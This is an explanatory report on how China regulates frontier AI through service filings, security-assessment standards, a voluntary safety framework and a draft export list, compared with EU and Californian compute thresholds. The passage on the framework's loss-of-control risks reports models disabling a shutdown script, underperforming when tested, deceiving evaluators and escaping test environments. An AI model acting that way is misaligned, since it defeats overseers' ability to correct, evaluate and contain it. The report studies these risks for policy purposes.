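# China's approach to frontier AI regulation without compute thresholds, and its proposals for global AI governance

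## Compute thresholds and how Chinese AI rules are made

China regulates generative artificial intelligence mainly at the point where a service reaches the public. Before offering a chatbot to Chinese users, a company must, in practice, complete an assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This duty applies regardless of how much computing power went into the model. The European Union and California instead place their heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, a legal trigger known as a compute threshold. Such thresholds are meant to pick out frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. China's filing rules also cover frontier models, but only because they cover public chatbots in general.

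### Counting the operations

Training a model means repeatedly showing it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

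For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the next token, then about four more operations to work out how to correct the parameters. The word "active" is included because many recent models send each token through only part of the network.

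DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is old by now but makes a convenient worked case, because DeepSeek published the numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for any one token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

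The total can also be estimated from the hardware used. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Over those hours, 3.3 × 10^24 operations works out to about 330 trillion per second per chip. That is around a third of the chip's rated 16-bit speed, which is plausible for a large run. An outsider who had only the chip hours would have to guess that fraction to estimate the total. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research centre, covers both methods and notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that a standard method is needed.

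Compute thresholds appeal to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer has to plan a big training run and reserve the chips, so it can estimate the total compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also a rough guide to capability. More training compute goes with lower prediction error, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can verify the compute figure without revealing a developer's secrets, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect small firms.

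### The figures elsewhere, and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classes it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* text, current to July 2026. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider may contest this. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the capabilities or impact equivalent. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

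Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

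California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and makes it part of the definition of a frontier model, rather than a presumption that developers can rebut. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These larger developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months.

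New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. However, it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

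It is less clear whether South Korea has a binding compute threshold. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The science ministry's draft of the decree set a threshold of 10^26, above which operators may have to draw up a risk management plan and measures to protect users (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalize the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025). But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a signed decree without the draft's safety provisions. Because these accounts conflict, it is safer to treat the threshold as announced than as binding.

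The 10^26 threshold appeared earlier in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the federal government of training runs above that size, report how they secured the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues found no comprehensive federal AI statute in the United States as of August 2026.

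### What the number misses

Critics of compute thresholds object that the link between compute and capability weakens over time. Better algorithms let a later model match an earlier one with less computation, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours thresholds, accepts that innovation would soon make any fixed one out of date. Most compute estimates are based on pre-training, the long first training run, but developers now put more computation into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, and into letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this longer computation could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it. DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model released in January 2025, is a partial example. DeepSeek made it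 by further training V3, a model well under both the European and Californian thresholds.

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. They think crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Capability would be a better guide to risk, but nobody can measure it early enough to decide which models to examine. Heim and Koessler also say regulators should revise the threshold as the technology changes.

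The reply that a threshold is only a filter seems right about harmless models that cross the line, since their developers only have to do some testing and reporting. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models that stay below the line. The EU can designate some of these smaller models, which covers part of the gap. SB 53 has no equivalent power, although its findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 as the main threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation when they are used. That rule would cover R1 and presumably a great many other models, and regulators would have to decide what sort of later training counts.

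Updates to compute thresholds have been slow so far, and it isn't obvious whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower them, while the growing number of developers above them, many with models that testing shows to be fairly safe, is a reason to raise them. In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local firms. By April 2026, tens of models looked set to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The July 2026 text of the Act keeps the 10^25 threshold, even though the Commission can amend it by delegated act, without new legislation. California's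 Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the definition itself.

### What harmonizing thresholds would involve

Harmonization means making different countries' rules match, or having each country accept the others' tests and categories. For compute thresholds, the simplest version is a single shared number. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP currently falls under the systemic-risk presumption in Europe but outside SB 53. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds is smaller than it looks, because Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate that would cover the gap in about 20 months.

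*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard that has already emerged for extra scrutiny, which fits the American states better than it fits Europe. Proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and the four that name figures for total training compute range from 10^22 to 10^27. Governments would license or monitor training above some of these thresholds and forbid it above others.

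Jurisdictions with the same compute threshold could still classify a model differently if they count compute differently. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds its threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which would leave the model below the threshold. This was reasonable in 2024, when fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but the case for it has weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation at the point of use have grown in relative importance. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes the computation spent on generating synthetic training data,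 which SB 53 does not mention.

Under mutual recognition, each country would keep its own trigger and accept the other's tests or filings as good enough, so they would not need a common compute threshold or a common way of counting compute. California's SB 53 has a small domestic version of this for incident reporting. The state may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that declares it will follow the federal rule, and does so, also complies with California's. Between countries, each regulator would have to trust that the other's assessment looks for the same dangers, which is probably harder to agree on than a compute threshold.

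### The ranks of Chinese rules

If China adopted a compute threshold, how binding it was would depend on the legal force of the instrument that contained it. Four kinds of instrument matter most for AI.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and above all the others | Data Security Law |
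| Departmental measures | The CAC and other ministries, often jointly | Binding | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
| Technical standards | The state standards authorities; the committee TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | Some mandatory, most recommended | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Voluntary frameworks | Expert and standards bodies, including TC260 | None of their own | AI Safety Governance Framework |

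The top row contains no general AI statute. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (4 November 2026) reports that China still has no unified national law on AI, though a planning official had promised the day before to speed up work on one. Heim and Koessler cite a 2024 draft AI law, apparently written by academics with no official standing, that did list training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" needing stricter safety measures.

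The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below national laws and above departmental measures. Local rules rank below both laws and State Council regulations, and *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) notes that a local regulation is invalid if it contradicts either. A Chinese province could therefore hardly lead the country by passing its own frontier AI law, as California and New York have done.

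Most of the binding rules written specifically for AI are departmental measures. The main ones cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis" or AI-generated media (January 2023) and generative AI services (August 2023). *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) calls these "national laws", as English-language accounts often do, but the CAC issued them together with other departments and the legislature did not vote on them. Under China's Legislation Law, a department needs a basis in a law or a State Council regulation before it can add to the duties of citizens or companies, so the AI measures rely on older statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The paper also found that, as of June 2024, none of the Chinese rules regulated by compute. A figure of 10^26 has since appeared in an October 2026 draft, but in a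 list of technologies subject to export controls.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works on the two lower rows. A recommended standard is not binding by itself, but it can become nearly binding when a regulator uses it as the checklist for an assessment that companies have to pass. A change to the standard then changes what companies must do, without any new law or measure. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework is not tied to such an assessment. It sets out risks and suggested responses, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than binding legislation does and still carry no penalty.

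## Registering algorithms and generative AI services

China's filing duties come from three sets of departmental measures, which took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. They cover different technologies, but all three require providers to file if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning that it can shape opinion or move people to act.

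### Three rules with one trigger

The first set, the Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation, covers software that recommends, ranks, searches, schedules or generates content. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces the rules to public anger at online shops that charged customers different prices and at platforms whose algorithms put pressure on delivery workers. Within ten working days of starting its service, a provider that meets the test must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a short text for publication. Later rules reuse this process, known as the algorithm filing.

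Deepfakes prompted the second rule, on deep synthesis, in January 2023. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), it extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to a service provider. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the example of Baidu, which filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and website and again for the products it sells to businesses.

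The CAC published a draft of the third rule in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a rush to build Chinese chatbots. The final Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). A service that meets the public-opinion test needs a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing.

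The rules do not define the test. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, find that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, from chatbots to image generators. It does not consider training compute or the number of parameters. The 2022 provisions do tell regulators to grade services, but the criteria are their influence on public opinion, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm steers users' behaviour, not the size of the model.

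Article 19 is the closest the Interim Measures come to addressing compute. It requires providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data if inspectors ask. Officials who also knew a model's parameter count could use this information to estimate its training compute, but the Measures impose no obligations based on that estimate.

### Why the trigger is public reach

The wording predates chatbots. In 2017 the CAC issued rules on new technology in online news services, which based the level of security assessment on the technology's influence on news and opinion, its capacity for social mobilization and the resulting content risks. The regulator later applied the same idea to recommendation feeds, and then to generative AI, to decide which products needed closer scrutiny.

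The Interim Measures treat the provider of a chatbot much like a publisher. The provider has the same responsibility as a producer of online content, must uphold "core socialist values", and must stop and report illegal output. A regulator with these concerns has reason to look at the size of the audience, since a small model with millions of users can spread far more banned material than a huge one in a laboratory. Services offered to the public face a security review before launch, whereas providers largely police algorithmic discrimination themselves. Asia Society infers from this pattern of duties that controlling information is the government's top priority. The scholars Zou and Zhang also read the Measures as aimed at public-facing services, and above all at the safety of their content.

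### One chatbot's route to the public list

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to launch it. It would normally start with the algorithm filing, which it completes online and which Bit Wise's sources describe as largely a formality. The harder part is the generative AI filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination a "dual filing" requirement. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, gives the steps of the second filing:

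1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a security assessment report. It also assembles its service agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It hands these over with test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some with them off.
4. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model falls short, the company changes it or the papers and submits again.
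5. The provincial office passes a successful application to the central CAC, which carries out its own review of the papers and the technology.
6. If the central CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. If not, the company has to file again.

The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model produces before any keyword blocker catches it. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in interviews between April and June 2024 that the process can take several rounds of further training. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests themselves, and some said outside agencies do.

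A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler process, application registration with the local CAC office. According to the Guangzhou guide, it does not have to submit a security assessment report. In either case, the app must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

The difference mattered to Apple. In 2024, a senior CAC official said that approval would be simple for foreign device makers if they used Chinese models that already had it, and a "difficult and long process" otherwise (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices, was still waiting in March 2026, when a software fault briefly switched it on for some Chinese users (Ma, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*, 2026). It appeared on a CAC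 list on 15 July, together with services from Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi and three other phone makers (Caixin, *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence*, 2026).

### What the tests measure

The security assessment follows a technical standard that TC260 first published in February 2024 as a non-binding technical document. Jia observed in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is still a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, and Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for the generative AI filing.

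An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

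To test for these risks, the company builds three banks of questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank is there so that a model can't pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, and it must include ordinary questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The company must update all three banks monthly.

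| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

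Under an earlier check on data sources, a company may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

The pass marks are averages over all the risks, so a model could fail every question on one risk and still pass. If a main bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum 50 on the promotion of terrorism, a model that answered all 50 badly would lose only about 2.5 percentage points. In a refusal bank of 500 questions, the minimum of 20 for one risk makes up 4% of the total, and a model may fail 5%. Officials can run harsher tests through the test accounts, but they don't publish those tests.

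For frontier models, the contents of the list matter more than the arithmetic. The list has no separate entry for help with biological or chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, or for models that evade human control. A catch-all for other illegal content might cover some of these risks, but companies don't have to write questions about them. The standard does require developers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and to guard against malicious inputs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

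### How many services have filed

Between the end of 2024 and October 2026, the number of filed services roughly quadrupled and the number of registered applications grew about ninefold. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

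| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Between January and October 2026, 497 services completed the filing and 520 applications completed registration, which is the lighter process. In both earlier years, new filings had outnumbered new registrations.

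The older algorithm register is separate and much longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, about 87% of them for generative AI. Roughly three-quarters of the organisations had only one entry. Some of the growth may be due more to subsidies than to the legal requirement to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the highest fine in the 2022 provisions for failing to file.

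### A record or a licence?

The Chinese word for filing, *beian* (备案), means putting something on record, and the legal texts mostly support that reading. The 2022 provisions let a company file after it has launched. The regulator must accept complete papers within 30 working days, and the only stated ground for refusal is missing material. The Interim Measures cover licences in a separate article, which applies only where another law or regulation requires one. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, sees the requirement as lenient, saying lawyers had told her that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices.

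Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy whom Bit Wise also quotes, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his account, regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by refusing to accept a registration until they were satisfied that the model was safe. The Guangzhou guide supports his account, since it has officials test the model and send it back if it fails. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and add that the rounds of consultation and testing have no explicit legal basis.

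App stores help to enforce the filing requirement. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that one large store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. Some stores now demand an algorithm filing number before listing a new app, according to Pi and colleagues. When Apple Intelligence went live in China by accident, a Shanghai lawyer told The Next Web that the company risked administrative penalties (*Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*). If Apple had only needed to file within ten days of launch, it would have had little to fear from a fault that it fixed at once.

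It is harder to tell how often the CAC rejects a model, because it publishes only successful filings. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The Chinese news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that developers had filed about 45% of the country's 305 models. This is poor evidence of refusals, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them publicly.

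Distinguishing the two filings resolves much of the disagreement. The algorithm filing is a record, but the generative AI filing is in effect a licence to launch, at least for a company offering its own model to the public. Zhang's description fits application registration better, though it may also have been true of some companies in 2023, when practice was still changing from month to month. Chinese lawyers also disagree about the legal nature of the algorithm filing. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, reviews that dispute and argues that the law should treat the filing as a factual act of administration, roughly a record that grants no right by itself.

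The licensing interpretation is more relevant to frontier safety. Under it, a Chinese regulator already tests models before release and can keep them off the market. The regulator could in principle use these powers to look for dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden content.

### The filing regime as frontier regulation

Because the trigger is public reach, the regime covers many models that a compute threshold would miss, such as those behind the phone services of July 2026. A model with 3 billion parameters, a plausible size for a phone, would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. In China it still needs a filing, and the 2025 standard has special rules for it, including a keyword filter on the device and safety logs. This wide coverage is an advantage if the worry is a chatbot that misleads or harms its users, and developers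 cannot escape it by training more efficiently.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures leaves a gap by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, say that the CAC added it after public comments, and that it lightened the burden on model development and reassured companies that wanted AI for their own staff. As a result, a developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, and use it for its own research without filing anything under the Interim Measures. Such a model could still be stolen or escape the developer's control.

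A related weakness is that the regulator first tests a model after training, because a company files when it has something to launch. The EU expects notice earlier, once a developer can foresee crossing its compute threshold. The register also tracks services more closely than models. Pi and colleagues report that DeepSeek first appeared on the algorithm register in June 2024 and had only two entries by November 2025, so at most one was added after V3 and R1 came out. The standard calls for companies to reassess a model after an important update, but they do this in-house.

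It is also unclear how the rules apply to open models. Asia Society points out that the Interim Measures do not distinguish between running a model as a service and publishing it for download. The CAC can order a service to stop, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of a model.

How much the exemption matters depends on what Chinese developers do with their best models. If they want domestic users for those models, the models will eventually come before the CAC. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Ernie Bot. The exemption would matter much more if a developer kept its strongest model for internal use, or sold it only to businesses or abroad. Bit Wise thought some companies might turn more to business customers, or launch abroad first while they waited for a filing result in China, though regulators may have applied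 the rules to some enterprise products too.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, partly fills the gap in rules for internal use. It includes dedicated AI compliance provisions and has a wider reach outside China (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*). As a national law, it gives ministries a firmer basis for new duties, which could extend beyond public services. Closing the gap would probably still take a further rule that specifies which models to test and for what.

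The other is a safety benchmark. In July a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build it, saying existing frameworks were inadequate (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human review, including attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, which should be more demanding than a fixed bank of questions. But the plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2025 standard, which the same centre helped to draft. If the risks are also the same, the benchmark will test more rigorously for subversion, discrimination and leaked personal data but will still have no separate test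 for help with a biological weapon.

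## Risk grades, and a compute figure in the draft export list

China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives a good deal of attention to cyberattacks by AI and models that evade human control, two dangers missing from the filing tests. TC260, the committee that wrote the tests, released version 3.0 of this voluntary document on 14 September 2026. According to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

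### How the framework grades risk

National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists three factors for grading risk: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. It calls for safeguards that match the grade. Scale of application means how widely people use a system, not the size of the model. Training compute is not listed, although the Chinese list ends with 等, which can mean "and so on". A small model that helps to run a power grid could therefore get a higher risk grade than a far larger one that writes advertising copy. A large training run would affect the grade only indirectly, by making the system more intelligent.

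Elsewhere, the framework treats computing power as something to protect. The committee warns that flaws in chips, or in the platforms that allocate them, could let attackers steal a model's weights or hijack a training run. It also lists certain countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk. It names no country, but the United States is the obvious candidate.

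The passages on loss of control are quite specific. In the preface, the committee says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and it calls for vigilance about whether the technology will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. Its list of risks includes models that take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems. It also calls for work on shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks.

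Europe and California set their compute thresholds because of similar worries. National Technical Committee 260 links these worries to how autonomously a system acts, and says the problem will grow as models become more autonomous. Autonomy seems a better guide to danger than compute once a system exists, but it doesn't help a regulator decide before training which projects to watch.

The emphasis on autonomy is fairly new. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents it as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the first version concentrated on risks within the technology and risks from its use. The second added wider effects, such as those on jobs and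 ethics, along with principles for trustworthy AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

Version 3.0 gives AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and robots their own risk categories. Wen says this is because what agents do online now affects the physical world. The appendix on managing agents is nine pages long, and the one on grading is three. According to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the new version also puts more weight than earlier ones on grading and on measures that companies can carry out.

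Wen also said that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies, even though it isn't binding. If they do, the grades could matter in practice, much as the recommended standard behind the filing tests does.

### The draft export list

A month later, a compute figure did appear in a Chinese draft, but for a different purpose, controlling exports. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

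Nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, as CSET explains in its translation of the July 2025 catalogue. A company can apply for a licence to export a restricted technology. Other laws and regulations, rather than the catalogue, cover how officials review applications.

The ministries set out the technical criteria in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives further detail on the agents. The main AI items are these:

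| Technology | Proposed status | What brings it onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Prohibited | Training on China's "core data", followed by use in a service |
| Large models | Restricted | Training on "important data", followed by use in a service |
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | Any one of: at least 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-10 capability ranking |
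| Agents | Prohibited | High performance, and use mainly in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Agents | Restricted | For example, planning chains of at least 20 subtasks, running at least 60 agents at once or using at least 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | The function itself |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted | The function itself |
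| AI chips | Restricted | Design at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | Technology for more than 10,000 accelerator cards |

"Core data" and "important data" are classes in Chinese data law, and core data is the more sensitive. A model of any size could be on the list if it was trained on either.

### Three tests for a large model

The figure of 10^26 matches California's threshold, but a model that falls short of it can still meet one of the other two tests. Take an invented sparse model with 2 trillion parameters, of which it uses 50 billion for any one token, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

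6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the compute figure and just below the EU's threshold. The draft would still restrict the model because it has 2 trillion parameters. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same design, the developer would need to train it on about 333 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion tokens, the model would have to use about 556 billion parameters for each token, more than a quarter of the total. For very sparse models, the size test is likely to apply long before the compute test.

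荣 names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, too few for the size test, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, so it would meet the ranking test. The ministry has not named any models, and Token Runner could not confirm which ones the list would cover.

The compute test could still matter for a smaller, denser model. A model with 600 billion parameters, well below the size limit, would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 28 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for each token. If it had dropped out of the top ten, compute would be the only ground for restricting it. Token Runner does not specify whether reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data counts towards the total, which could decide borderline cases.

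The ranking test is the most unusual of the three. The annex defines it as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The test tracks capability directly and stays current without anyone amending a number. But a company can't know while planning a model whether it will need a licence. The model's licensing status could also change between signing a contract and delivery, because a few strong releases by competitors might push it out of the top ten. Different evaluations also produce different top tens, so a model's status could depend on which ones are used.

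### What counts as an export

The ministry's spokesperson explained the scope in a question-and-answer session, which 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces in full. The controls apply when restricted technology is transferred from China to another place abroad. Installing a restricted model on overseas servers counts as a transfer, presumably because the company has to send the weights there. Giving foreign customers access through an API, app, website or online software does not count, and neither does running a lightweight version on a user's device.

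A Chinese company could therefore sell API access to a restricted model worldwide without an export licence, but would need one to install the same model in a foreign bank's data centre. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) makes the same distinction between API access and overseas deployment.

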